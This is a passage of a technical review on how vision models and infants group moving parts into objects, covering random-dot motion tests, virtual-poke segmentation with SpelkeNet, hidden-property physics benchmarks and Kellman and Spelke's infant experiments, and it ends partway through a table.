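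For testing, they used 100 new videos and a random-dot version of each. To make a random-dot version:

1. Scatter 500 dots over a blank frame.
2. Move each dot by the true motion at its position in the original video.
3. After eight frames, remove the dot and place a new one at random.
4. Continue until the end of the video.

A single frame looks like a random scatter of dots, but an observer who follows the dots over time can see a patch that moves differently from its surroundings. None of the models had trained on such videos. An ideal motion estimator would give the same output for both versions, so a large drop in segmentation performance suggests that the estimator depends on appearance.

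Forty of the estimators were neural networks for optical flow, the displacement of each pixel from one frame to the next. These networks compute features for two frames separately and then match them. They learn the features from rendered or real videos that have ordinary textures and contain nothing like a field of dots. The other estimator was a motion-energy model from neuroscience.

### How motion energy works

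A motion-energy model treats the video as a block with two dimensions for the image and a third for time. A dot at rest traces a line parallel to the time axis, while a moving dot traces a slanted line whose slant gives its speed and direction. The model measures motion by detecting these slanted patterns, much as an edge detector finds slanted lines in an image.

A simplified example with a single row of pixels shows why this works for almost any texture. Suppose each pixel has a brightness $I$ of either +1 or −1 at random, and the whole row moves at $v$ pixels per frame. A filter tuned to speed $u$ adds up $n$ pixels along the corresponding slant and squares the total:

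$$E_u = \Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} I(x + uk,\; t + k)\Big)^2 .$$

If $u = v$, the filter follows the same piece of the pattern from frame to frame, so all $n$ values are equal. Their total is $n$ or $-n$, and the energy is $n^2$. If $u$ is any other whole number, the filter picks up unrelated pixels, and the energy averages $n$. Over nine frames, the energy is 81 at the correct speed and averages 9 at the others. Squaring removes the sign, so it doesn't matter which pixels are light and which are dark.

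The energy at one position is noisy, since unrelated pixels sometimes match by chance. Averaging over neighboring positions makes it more reliable.

In two dimensions, a long edge seen through a small window shows only its speed at right angles to itself, because sliding it along its own length doesn't change the view. If an edge has a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{m}$ (of length 1) and visible speed $s$, its true velocity $\mathbf{v}$ can be any vector that satisfies $\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{v} = s$. Two edges at different angles that share a velocity are enough to determine it. If a square's vertical edge moves right at 2 pixels per frame and its horizontal edge moves up at 1, the square must be moving 2 right and 1 up per frame.

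Tangemann and colleagues used a model that Simoncelli and Heeger published in 1998 to explain how neurons respond in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the visual cortex. It has two stages:

- Slanted filters measure motion energy over nine frames. The model blurs their squared responses across neighboring positions and normalizes them, so that high-contrast patterns don't dominate.
- A second set of filters combines the responses that fit a single velocity, which resolves the ambiguity of edges. The model then squares, blurs and normalizes again.

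The model does all this at five image scales. Tangemann and colleagues rewrote it as a convolutional network but kept its original weights, which were not chosen for segmenting videos.

### What transferred and what did not

The table gives the intersection over union for the motion-energy model and some of the flow networks. It shows the version of each network that did best on dots, except for FlowFormer++, where it shows the version that did best on the original videos.

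| Motion estimator | Year | Original videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion energy | 1998 | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow | 2022 | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowNet2 SD | 2017 | 0.828 | 0.377 |
| PWC-Net | 2018 | 0.729 | 0.347 |
| RAFT | 2020 | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| FlowFormer++ | 2023 | 0.908 | 0.092 |

FlowFormer++ was the best on ordinary videos but nearly useless on dots. The motion-energy model was middling on ordinary videos, but it beat the best flow network on dots by more than 20 percentage points. Older flow networks generally transferred better than newer ones, with GMFlow as the main exception.

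The motion-energy model takes nine frames as input, while the flow networks compare two, so its advantage might have come from having more information. Tangemann and colleagues tested this by giving most of the flow networks the same nine frames. This tended to improve scores on the original videos, but no network scored above 0.221 on dots. They also tried OCLR, a more elaborate segmentation model that uses RAFT's flow estimates. It scored 0.838 on the original videos and 0.026 on dots. So neither the number of frames nor the small segmentation network seems to explain the gap.

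Unlike textured surfaces, dots also leave most of the frame blank, so even a perfect estimator has to fill in the motion between them. The blurring in the motion-energy model does this automatically. When Tangemann and colleagues removed it, the score on dots fell from 0.600 to 0.421, while the score on ordinary videos rose slightly. Part of the model's advantage may therefore come from handling sparse input. Normalization mattered even more. Without it, the model scored 0.018 on dots and only 0.400 on ordinary videos.

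In another experiment, which is more relevant to natural abstractions, Tangemann and colleagues trained the weights of the motion-energy model together with those of the segmentation network.

| Weights of the motion-energy model | Original videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| Second-stage filters fine-tuned | 0.776 | 0.563 |
| Filters of both stages fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.468 |
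| First-stage filters fine-tuned, second stage learned from scratch | 0.827 | 0.395 |
| Everything learned from scratch | 0.593 | 0.027 |

In the first four rows, each gain on ordinary videos comes with a loss on dots. The architecture can represent a solution that transfers, since the original weights are such a solution, but training moved away from it. The last row is harder to interpret because that model also did poorly on ordinary videos, so its training may have gone wrong.

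This counts against the idea that any good learner will arrive at a measure of motion that doesn't depend on texture. But it is a limited test, because every surface in the training videos had an ordinary texture, and a filter that exploits ordinary textures does better on such videos than one that ignores texture. Training on videos with many kinds of surface, including dots, might well favor a more general solution.

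The true masks also limit what the study can show about objects. The segmentation network learned from examples which region to mark, and because each video contained exactly one moving object, it never had to determine how many there were. The study tests whether motion remains a usable cue when appearance changes, not whether a model would discover objects by motion without help.

### How people see the dots

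Researchers already knew that people can recognize animals and objects in random-dot videos, but nobody had measured how well people segment them. People can't easily report a mask directly, so Tangemann and colleagues asked them about shape. A random shape made of dots crossed the screen for one second, and the participant then chose which of two clear outlines matched it. Because the outlines appeared only afterwards, participants had to find and remember the shape without knowing what to look for.

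Twelve people each completed 500 trials after 20 practice trials. The models segmented the same videos and chose whichever outline overlapped more with their mask. People did better than every flow-based model, many of which scored near chance. The motion-energy model did slightly better than the average participant and about as well as the best participants.

This doesn't show that the model processes the dots the way people do. The participants sometimes pressed the wrong key or lost concentration, which lowered their scores, and two very different methods can reach the same accuracy. A stronger comparison would check whether the model and people get the same videos right and wrong. Tangemann and colleagues made a partial version of this comparison by counting the dots that lay inside only one of the two shapes. The motion-energy model matched people across different numbers of these informative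 dots, and the best flow models did not.

### Grouping dots without training on masks

Li and colleagues compared errors more directly. Their model, GenMatter, doesn't learn from masks. It assumes that a scene consists of clusters of matter, each of which moves almost rigidly, and searches for the clusters that best explain the observed motion. A cluster with center $c$, rotation $R$ and translation $t$ predicts that matter at position $p$ will move by

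$$\bar{v} = t + (R - I)(p - c),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Small pieces of matter join the cluster that best predicts their motion and is also close to them.

In the experiment, 150 people watched random-dot videos, 27 in total, and judged whether two highlighted dots belonged to the same object. GenMatter's accuracy on each video correlated closely with the participants' ($r^2 = 0.86$). Without the clusters, $r^2$ was 0.41 or lower, and for FlowSAM, a trained network that segments optical flow, it was 0.04.

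GenMatter made some of the same mistakes as people. In one video, an object slid slowly, and 84 percent of people wrongly judged that the two dots belonged together. GenMatter made the same error in 88 percent of its runs. When an object rotated quickly, both people and GenMatter were right most of the time.

FlowSAM did much better on the camouflaged rotating objects that Li and colleagues rendered with dense textures. Its average intersection over union was 0.67, compared with 0.72 for GenMatter. This is consistent with the suspicion that sparse dots cause much of the difficulty for flow-based models.

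GenMatter comes closer than the Tangemann models to finding objects unaided, but it relies on a built-in assumption that objects are compact and nearly rigid. Its success is good evidence that this assumption explains a lot of human grouping, but weak evidence that a learner would arrive at it without help.

### Recognizing actions in dots

Another follow-up casts doubt on how far the motion-energy result extends. In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) showed people and models ordinary videos of five actions, such as push-ups and jumping jacks, then tested both groups on two versions without normal appearance. One version moved dense random noise along with the action, and the other used 500 short-lived dots. The table gives the proportion of correct answers, with chance at 0.20.

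| | Ordinary videos | Dense noise | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Two-stream model with coherence gate | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Same model without the gate | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Two-stream model with motion energy | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Image stream only | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two-stream models combine a network for images with a network for motion. The motion-energy version, which uses the code of Tangemann and colleagues, did well on dense noise but was close to chance on dots, even though their number and lifetime were the same as before. This may be because the background in these action videos is often still, so the constant flicker of replaced dots masks the moving person. Motion energy alone doesn't guarantee transfer, because the network that interprets it also has to handle the new input.

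The coherence gate is a simple version of common fate. For each position, it averages the directions of motion in a 9 × 9 pixel neighborhood. The average is close to 1 when the directions agree and close to 0 when they are random. The gate suppresses motion where the average is below 0.3, which removes much of the flicker. Adding it nearly doubled the model's accuracy on dots. However, recognizing a push-up doesn't require an accurate outline of the person, so none of these scores measures how well a model finds boundaries.

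### Where common fate fails

Common fate can't separate an object at rest from the floor it stands on, which is a problem for models that depend on motion during training. Singh and colleagues compare STEVE with a version of SAVi trained on optical flow. On MOVi-D, which includes static objects, SAVi scored 19.4 percent on ARI-FG and STEVE scored 47.7 percent. The two models also have different decoders, so static objects may not explain the whole gap.

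A moving camera makes everything in the image move, including the background, which can make objects harder or easier to separate. The flow-trained SAVi scored only 2.7 percent on MOVi-E, which adds camera motion to MOVi-D, but STEVE's score rose slightly to 52.2 percent. Singh and colleagues suggest that camera motion helps reveal objects by creating relative motion between them. This works only if the camera changes position. If it just turns on the spot, near and far surfaces shift in the same way, so a static object moves with its background.

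Because GenMatter's prediction includes rotation, it can keep a turning object in one piece, unlike a rule that compares only directions of motion. A strict rule about rigid motion would still split a body at its joints. When a person bends an elbow, no single rotation and translation fits both the forearm and the upper arm. GenMatter tolerates some deviation from rigid motion, but a rule loose enough to keep a swinging arm attached to its body may also attach a bag that someone else is carrying alongside.

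Separate objects that move at the same velocity cause the opposite error. If four objects each move in one of four equally likely directions, there is about a 91 percent chance that at least two move the same way. Designers can make this rare by drawing velocities from a continuous range, and a model can often separate the objects anyway if there is a gap between them. But two touching blocks that slide at the same velocity produce the same motion whether or not they are glued together, and only a push would reveal the difference.

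## Scenes in which pushing reveals what belongs together

When two blocks slide in step, a video can't show whether a hidden rod joins them, because whatever set both blocks moving could also explain why they stay in step. Pushing one block can show whether they are joined. The push comes from outside the scene and we choose how it moves the first block, so the blocks' shared history can't explain why the second one responds.

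### Four pokes on two blocks

Suppose the blocks lie side by side, and we poke the left one four times, moving it by one unit to the right, up, left and down. After each poke we put everything back. Let $f_r$ be the movement that poke $r$ gives the left block and $d_r(u)$ the displacement of location $u$. The score of a location is the average dot product

$$s(u) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4} f_r \cdot d_r(u).$$

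The dot product of two movements of length 1 is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The left block always moves with the poke, so it scores 1. The right block's score depends on how it relates to the left one.

| Right block | Right | Up | Left | Down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joined by a hidden rod | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
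| Separate, but drifting right by itself | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Touching the left block, but not joined | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A single poke to the right would give a score of 1 in the last three rows. Poking in opposite directions cancels the drift, since the block drifts right either way. It also reduces the effect of contact, because a loose block can be pushed but not pulled.

The rod's row assumes that the joined blocks don't turn, but poking a rigid body away from its center of mass usually turns it. If we push the left end of a thin, uniform, horizontal rod up a small distance on a frictionless surface, its right end moves down half as far. The right end's responses to the four pokes are then 1, −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which again average 0.25. The average therefore can't distinguish the far end of a rigid rod from a loose block that is only touching, although the four separate responses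 can. Counting everything above 0.5 as part of the object would cut off the last third of the rod. Poking near the center of mass avoids most of this problem.

### Imagining the push

*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) uses a video-prediction network instead of pushing objects by hand, with a robot or in a simulator. The network is trained on pairs of frames from ordinary videos. It receives the whole first frame but only about 1 percent of the patches in the second, and predicts the rest. Over a fraction of a second, most of a scene consists of chunks that shift slightly, so the network can take the appearance from the first frame and the motion from the few visible patches of the second.

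This makes it possible to find an object in a still image:

1. Choose a patch.
2. Make a second frame that is blank except for a copy of that patch, shifted a little.
3. Let the network fill in the rest of the second frame.
4. Measure the optical flow between the original image and the prediction.
5. Count every pixel that moved as part of the same object as the patch.

The network has no slots and never receives a mask. If it moves a whole horse when one patch of the horse moves, it must have learned from video that these pixels tend to move together.

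A shifted patch can also mean that the camera moved, in which case the whole picture should shift. Bear and colleagues therefore trained a version that takes head motion as an additional input, and set that input to zero to indicate a still camera. They also repeated the procedure with different patches, directions and distances, and grouped locations whose amounts of movement were correlated across repetitions.

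Objects that touch are harder to separate because moving one often moves the other. Bear and colleagues acknowledge that this problem gets worse as the network's predictions become more accurate. To address it, they add a "stop" patch, which appears in the second frame at its original position, so the network has to predict a frame in which one place moves and another stays still. This is a useful test for the two blocks, since a loose block can stay behind while its neighbor slides away, but a block on a rigid rod can't.

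Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, tested the segments they got by poking COCO photographs by training a detector on them. The detector reached an average precision of 8.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent when trained the same way on segments from CutLER, which groups the features of a pretrained network, and 4.3 percent on those from FreeSOLO. Poking was therefore about as good as a strong method that doesn't use motion. COCO's labels don't quite match what moves together, so this result may understate the quality of the segments from poking.

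How the network hid patches during training mattered a lot. A comparison network with the same patch size and number of frames hid patches in every frame instead of only the last, and its predictions were blurry and lacked accurate object motion. Its images were also much further from real ones on a standard measure of distance (166.3, compared with 25.4). So training on video is not enough to make a network respond sensibly to pokes. Adding the segments to the network's other outputs barely improved predictions of whether two simulated objects would collide, raising accuracy from 75.5 to 75.9 percent.

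### How SpelkeNet finds an object

A poke can have more than one plausible result. If someone's hand moves, the rest of the body may stay still or move with it. Bear and colleagues' network predicts only one result, so it tends to blur the two together. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) replaced that network with SpelkeNet, which predicts a probability for each possible movement at each place in the image.

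SpelkeNet is a transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 7,000 hours of internet video and several existing video and 3D datasets. It works much like a language model. It takes a sequence of tokens for the patches of one image, an optional token for the camera's motion, and tokens for the movement at particular places. It then outputs a probability distribution over movement tokens at any other place. It finds an object in five steps.

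1. *Find what could move.* With the camera token set to zero motion, the network gives a distribution of movements for every location. Adding up the probabilities of all movements larger than a threshold gives the motion-affordance map. A chair or a cup should have a high value on this map, and a wall or the sky a low one.
2. *Apply a virtual poke.* The procedure picks a location with a high value and adds a movement token there. The camera token stays at zero, so that the network attributes the movement to a force on the object.
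3. *Predict the expected displacement.* If the network gives movement $v_j$ the probability $p_j(u)$ at location $u$, the expected displacement there is $\sum_j p_j(u)\,v_j$. The network can compute this for all locations at once. It can also fill in the movements one at a time, in random order, so that each depends on those before it. Averaging several such completions takes longer but works better, especially for people and other things with many moving parts.
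4. *Average over pokes.* The procedure repeats steps 2 and 3 at the same location with pokes in different directions, then computes the average dot product of poke and expected displacement, as in the example with two blocks.
5. *Apply a threshold.* Otsu's method, a standard way of dividing a set of values into a low group and a high group, chooses the cutoff. The high group is the object.

The network often moves other objects too, without being prompted to. These objects move in different directions from poke to poke, so most of their movement cancels in step 4, as the drifting block's did.

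In the hand example, the network may be unsure whether the torso will move with the hand. If the torso follows the hand in half of the imagined futures and stays still in the rest, averaging gives it a score of about 0.5. The cutoff then determines whether the final object is a hand or a person.

SpelkeNet finds all the objects in an image by poking many places and recording how each pixel moves in every completion. The dot product of two pixels' records measures how strongly the pixels move together, and a clustering procedure turns these values into segments.

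Under this procedure, moving together is symmetric, but real objects often don't behave that way. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom object in a stack, SpelkeNet correctly selected everything resting on it as well. Lifting the top object, however, would leave the bottom one in place. A single number for each pair of pixels can't represent this difference, so it can't distinguish a stack of loose books from a stack of glued ones.

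### SpelkeBench

Venkatesh and colleagues also needed images in which the correct segments are things that move as a unit. They started from EntitySeg, a collection of detailed, hand-labeled photographs. They first removed regions such as sky, ground and terrain, then went through the remaining categories by hand and removed things that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures. Finally, they selected 500 varied images whose remaining segments all fit the definition. They also labeled 50 images from robot recordings.

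The SpelkeBench labels record what people judge would move together in each photograph, and nobody pushed the objects to check. People judge this from the picture and from what they know about sinks and cups, so SpelkeBench can't show whether a model's answer depends on appearance.

In the main test, each model receives one point on an object and must return the whole object. SAM2 is a leading segmentation model that learned from labeled masks. DINO is a family of networks that learn from images without labels, and the table shows the version that did best. Recall is the percentage of true objects that a model finds, averaged over increasingly strict overlap thresholds. The mIoU here excludes the background.

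| Model | Recall | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| SAM2 | 48.2 | 62.3 |
| Counterfactual world model | 32.7 | 48.1 |
| DINO | 27.1 | 49.9 |

SpelkeNet did best on both measures. SAM2 often returned a printed design or a part of an object, and DINO tended to merge neighboring objects of the same kind. Some of SAM2's errors come from a different definition of a segment. A point on a bottle's logo could refer to the logo or the whole bottle, and SAM2 was trained on labels that include both kinds of region.

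The older counterfactual world model also uses pokes but had a slightly lower mIoU than DINO, so poking alone can't explain SpelkeNet's lead. SpelkeNet also has a different architecture and represents a poke as a movement instead of a copied patch.

The ranking is less clear when the methods have no point to start from. ProMerge, like CutLER, groups the features of a pretrained network. Precision is the percentage of proposed segments that match an object, and F1 combines precision and recall.

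| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 35 | 46 | 38 | 57 |
| ProMerge | 42 | 34 | 36 | 43 |
| CutLER | 41 | 32 | 34 | 42 |
| SAM2 | 11 | 62 | 17 | 68 |

SAM2 produces many overlapping candidate segments, and the scoring matches each true object with the best of them. This raises its recall and mIoU, but nearly nine out of ten of its segments match nothing. SpelkeNet has the highest F1, only two points above ProMerge. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that SpelkeNet's clustering procedure and some badly placed pokes limit its performance.

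A third test comes closer to checking predictions against real movement. 3DEditBench has 100 photographs of objects, each paired with a second that shows the correct result of moving or turning the object. An image editor receives a mask and has to produce the second photograph from the first. In all four editors that Venkatesh and colleagues tried, the edited object overlapped the real one better with SpelkeNet's masks than with SAM's. In the best editor, the overlap rose from 63.3 to 77.6 percent. This suggests that SpelkeNet's segments correspond to things that move as a unit.

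### Does appearance still drive the answer?

SpelkeNet is more encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis than most of the slot models. Its designers did not give it a fixed number of slots or windows that force objects to be compact. It learned to predict movement, and when they probed it, they found something close to everyday objects. The probe assumes that an object is whatever moves together, so the result shows that the network contains this information, but not that its own computation divides scenes into objects.

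A virtual poke in SpelkeNet applies no real force. The network bases its answer on a still image and on what it learned from natural videos, where the parts of a rigid object often share a color or material and have a visible outline. It may have learned that a region with a certain look moves as a unit. SpelkeNet includes the logo with the bottle, so it isn't just grouping patches of uniform color, but a network that recognizes bottles could also include the logo.

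Hidden coupling limits any such method. Two scenes can produce identical still images even though a concealed rod joins the blocks in only one of them. A model that sees only the image must make the same prediction for both, however much it trains on still images and imagined pokes. If half of all such pairs of blocks are joined by a rod, the model's best prediction is that the second block moves by half the poke's displacement, which gives a score of 0.5.

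Scenes that vary cues independently could separate what SpelkeNet has learned about which things move together from what it infers from appearance. Three tests seem especially useful, and its published evaluations include none of them.

- *Paint that crosses a solid object.* One image shows a solid bar, red on the left and blue on the right. Another shows two red blocks with a clear gap between them. A virtual poke should move the whole bar but only one of the blocks. A model that follows color would split the bar and might join the blocks.
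- *Texture that crosses a gap.* The same stripes run across two separate blocks and the table beneath them, so that only the gap and the shading show where a block ends. If the predicted movement spreads along the stripes, texture is driving it.
- *A real push before the imagined one.* The scene contains 64 identical cubes, and hidden rods join either the left and right halves or the top and bottom halves. The model first sees a video of a real push on one cube, and then has to predict what a poke on a different cube would do. All frames before the push are the same for both arrangements of rods, so only the response to the push can explain a difference in the model's predictions.

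SpelkeNet starts from one image, so the last test needs a different model that accepts a video as context. All three tests also need a fully aligned baseline in the same rendering style.

### Simulations with hidden mass and charge

Some existing simulations require a model to use interactions to infer what it can't see. They mostly hide properties of whole objects, such as mass, rather than which parts are joined, but they use the same basic format, in which the model sees some interactions and then answers questions.

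*ComPhy* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2022) contains videos of CLEVR-like objects that can be heavy or light, and can have a positive charge, a negative charge or none. Mass and charge are assigned independently of color, shape and material, and vary from one set of videos to the next, so that a model can't memorize a rule such as "red spheres are heavy". Each set has a five-second target video with three to five objects, and four two-second reference videos in which two or three of the same objects meet at different positions and speeds. Charge is a kind of causal coupling, because moving one charged object changes the force on another without contact.

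The 12,000 sets, 8,000 of them for training, come with about 100,000 questions. Some are factual, such as whether the cube is heavier than the cylinder. Others are about what will happen next (predictive) or what would happen if an object had a different mass or charge (counterfactual). To keep the task manageable, each set has at most one heavy object and at most one charged pair. Five objects allow 6 possibilities for mass and 21 for charge (no charged pair, or one of ten pairs with like or opposite charges). Together these make 126 combinations, or about 7 bits of hidden information.

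The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Predictive and counterfactual questions have several options, and each question counts as correct only if the model classifies every option correctly.

| | Factual | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no video | 39.0 | 28.7 | 12.5 |
| MAC, target video only | 68.6 | 32.2 | 16.0 |
| MAC, with reference videos | 65.8 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
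| ALOE, target video only | 54.3 | 35.2 | 20.8 |
| ALOE, with reference videos | 57.7 | 37.1 | 22.2 |
| People | 90.6 | 75.9 | 52.9 |

MAC and ALOE are models for visual reasoning, and ALOE had the best results on an earlier dataset of colliding objects. Adding the reference videos raised ALOE's scores by at most 3.4 points and lowered all of MAC's, even though these videos contain much of the evidence about mass and charge. Chen and colleagues simply joined the reference videos' features to those of the target video, so a better way of combining the videos might have helped more. Still, a model that scores 68.6 percent on factual questions with little use of the reference videos probably gets most of its points from what is visible.

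*Intrinsic Physical Concepts Discovery with Object-Centric Predictive Models* (2023) tested a model called PHYCINE on ComPhy. PHYCINE represents each object separately, infers the objects' properties from a few frames and predicts the frames that follow. *Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (2024) added real videos to ComPhy and found that leading video models still had limited success with the hidden properties. It also introduced PCR, which learns these properties from videos and accompanying language without detailed labels for every object.

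### Physion++ and paired scenes

*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses ThreeDWorld to create videos that hide an object's mass, friction, elasticity or deformability. Its nine scenarios include toppling dominoes, balls that bounce off walls, and cloth that slides down a ramp. Each video first shows an interaction that reveals the relevant property. Often a curtain then hides the scene while the objects move to new starting positions. The viewer then has to predict whether a red object will hit a yellow one.

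The test videos come in pairs that look identical when the prediction phase begins but differ in the hidden property and in the outcome. A model that relies only on the first frame of that phase must give the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right. With 96 pairs per property, it would answer 96 of the 192 questions about each property correctly. Pairs like these would work just as well for hidden rods as for hidden masses.

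Tung and colleagues also showed models a version of each video without the opening interaction. This should lower a model's score if it uses what it learns from the interaction, but no model's score reliably fell. Models that represent objects explicitly tended to predict better than those that don't, and a model that received the true 3D state and the hidden properties did better than those working from images. All the models did far worse than people, and their answers correlated poorly with people's. So representing objects, with slots or in some other way, helps with prediction but doesn't lead a model to work out how heavy an object is by watching it collide.

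### Hidden causal graphs

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) hides relations between objects, which brings it closer to the problem of hidden rods. In its "chemistry" environment, a causal graph specifies which objects affect which others. One version places the objects at random in every episode but keeps the graph fixed, so a model can't infer what an object affects from its position. The model can still learn the graph once and reuse it, so a test of hidden coupling should change the graph from scene to scene, as ComPhy does with mass and charge.

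The benchmark also has physics environments, with "observed" and "unobserved" settings. In the observed setting with five objects, an autoencoder model succeeded in 32 percent of one-step tasks, 4 percent of five-step tasks and 1 percent of ten-step tasks. A greedy baseline succeeded in at least 98 percent at every length, so the tasks were feasible.

In the chemistry environment with random positions, models did very well on metrics that rank their predictions, but their reconstructions and task performance were very poor. A test of coupling should therefore check whether a model correctly predicts the results of pushes, not just whether its internal states score well.

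### What changing one property can teach a model

In all these environments the designer decides what counts as an object. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about what interventions can add once this division is known. Each intervention, called a perturbation, changes one property of one object, such as its horizontal position or its hue. The model receives one image from before the change and one from after. The aim is to recover each property as a separate number, though the units and order of these numbers may differ from the originals.

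An ordinary network that turns the whole image into a single list of numbers has trouble with identical objects. Suppose four identical balls sit at the corners of a square. If the square rotates a quarter turn, every ball moves to the next corner but the picture is the same, so the network must give the same output. At some point during the rotation, the numbers that described one ball must have abruptly switched to describing another. Its output therefore can't reliably identify which object a perturbation changed.

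Even if each object has a distinctive mark that solves this problem, the ordinary network needs many kinds of perturbation. With $k$ objects that each have the same $d$ properties, earlier theory requires $kd$ independent perturbations. Mansouri and colleagues prove that $d$ are enough if the model divides the image into objects and applies the same encoder to each. With four objects and five properties, this is 5 perturbations instead of 20. Fewer are enough because what the shared encoder learns from moving one ball also applies to the other three.

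Their model combines a version of Slot Attention with a small network that maps each slot to a few numbers. In the simplest case, the additional loss is

$$\min_{i,j}\,\lVert \hat z'_j - (\hat z_i + \delta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_i$ describes slot $i$ before the change, $\hat z'_j$ describes slot $j$ after it, and $\delta$ is the change in one property. Taking the minimum over pairs of slots lets the model work out which object changed. In the main experiments it did not know the size of the change either.

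The tests used simple 2D shapes and rendered 3D ones, with two to four objects per image. The score is the average correlation between the recovered and true properties, where 1 is perfect. With four 2D objects and five properties, the object-centric model scored 0.94. An ordinary network scored 0.27, but 0.90 when every object had its own identifying mark. On the 3D images, the object-centric model scored 0.92, while a simple summary of slots trained only to reconstruct images scored 0.78.

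In practice, the object-centric model reduced the amount of training data needed by more than the theorem predicts. In another 2D test with four objects, it scored almost perfectly after training on 100 examples. The ordinary network needed about 100 times as many, even when the objects were marked.

None of this shows that interventions reveal where objects end. The theorem assumes a correct division into objects, and Mansouri and colleagues rely on results such as those of Brady and colleagues to justify that assumption. The perturbations also depend on the division, because each one changes a single object that the designer has already defined. For example, if an object changes hue, the pixels that differ between the two images trace its visible outline, apart from any that differ because of reflected light.

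When visual cues conflict, the choice of perturbation would affect what a model learns to group together. Suppose a red stripe runs across two loose blocks. Changing the stripe's hue alters pixels on both blocks, while pushing one block moves only part of the stripe. Training on hue changes would favor treating the stripe as a unit, while training on pushes would favor grouping the pixels of each block. A test of whether a model finds physical objects should therefore use pushes at arbitrary points and let the simulator determine what else moves.

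## Experiments on infants, adults and animals

People see things move when pushed and see things change color, so it isn't obvious whether their concept of an object follows motion or appearance. Any test of the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on the answer. Developmental psychologists have studied the question by showing infants real objects whose cues disagree. Asking adults to label photographs doesn't settle it, because the cues usually agree in photographs.

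### Spelke's four principles

Much of this work comes from Elizabeth Spelke, the psychologist after whom Spelke objects are named. Four principles summarize what infants seem to expect of objects:

- *Cohesion.* A moving object stays in one piece and doesn't merge with other objects.
- *Continuity.* An object moves along an unbroken path, so it can't get from one place to another without passing through the space between.
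- *Solidity.* Two objects can't be in the same place at the same time.
- *Contact.* Objects affect each other's motion only when they touch.

None of the four principles involves color, texture or exact shape. The contact principle also gives a reason to trust common fate. If two visible surfaces move together, and objects can't act on each other at a distance, the surfaces are probably connected somewhere out of sight. *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) offers this as one of two explanations of why adults group surfaces that move together. The other is a general preference for simple configurations.

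The principles fit solid, everyday objects better than physics in general. Spilled milk violates cohesion, and the charged objects in ComPhy violate contact.

### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke tested infants of about four months, who look less at a display the more often they see it. The infants watched a black rod whose ends stuck out above and below a block. Once their looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and showed them a complete rod and a rod with a gap where the block had been. An infant who had perceived one long rod should find the broken rod new and look at it longer.

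The table shows how much longer, in seconds, infants looked at each test object when it first appeared than at the original display when it was last shown. Each row is a different group of 16 infants.

| Original display | Complete object | Object with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Still rod and block | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Still triangle behind a block | 3.7 | 3.3 |
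| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Block moving in front of a still rod | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod above and red polygon below, moving together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

Infants looked much longer at the broken rod only when they had seen the visible parts of a rod move together behind a still block. Infants who had seen the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still looked about equally at both test objects, so the longer looking wasn't because broken rods are more interesting.

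The still rod had one color and straight, aligned edges, yet infants didn't seem to perceive it as connected. They didn't seem to perceive two short rods either, because the complete rod didn't surprise them. Another experiment showed that they had noticed the visible ends. Kellman and Spelke conclude that the infants had no definite impression of what lay behind the block.

The last row is the closest to a scene with conflicting cues. The polygon was red with black speckles and out of line with the rod, so color, texture and shape all suggested two objects while motion suggested one, and infants relied on motion. The 19.6 seconds in this row did not differ significantly from the 32.2 seconds for the plain rod, and Kellman and Spelke conclude from this that color and shape had no effect. But with only 16 infants in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

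Two later studies tested which kinds of motion produce the effect. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant Perception of Object Unity from Translatory Motion in Depth and Vertical Translation*, also found it when the rod moved up and down or toward and away from the infant. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the object itself must move, not just its image on the retina. This condition is stricter than the one most video models use, since optical flow also includes camera motion.

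### Lifting half of a two-colored object

Color might help young infants separate one object from another even if it doesn't help them join the parts of a single object. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Gestalt Relations and Object Perception*, using unfamiliar shapes made of stacked foam discs. One type of display had a single color and a smooth outline, while the other changed abruptly in both color and outline halfway up.

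Twelve adults rated whether they saw one object or two, on a scale from −7 (definitely two) to 7 (definitely one). They gave the one-color displays an average of 5.9 and the two-color displays −4.6. They also expected the bottom of a two-color display to stay on the table if someone lifted the top.

For infants, a hand actually lifted the top, and either the whole display rose or only its upper half did. An infant who perceived the display as a single object should look longer when it came apart. The table gives the average percentage of looking time that infants spent on the separated halves. The baseline infants saw only the outcomes, without the original display or the lifting.

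| Age | One color | Baseline | Two colors | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
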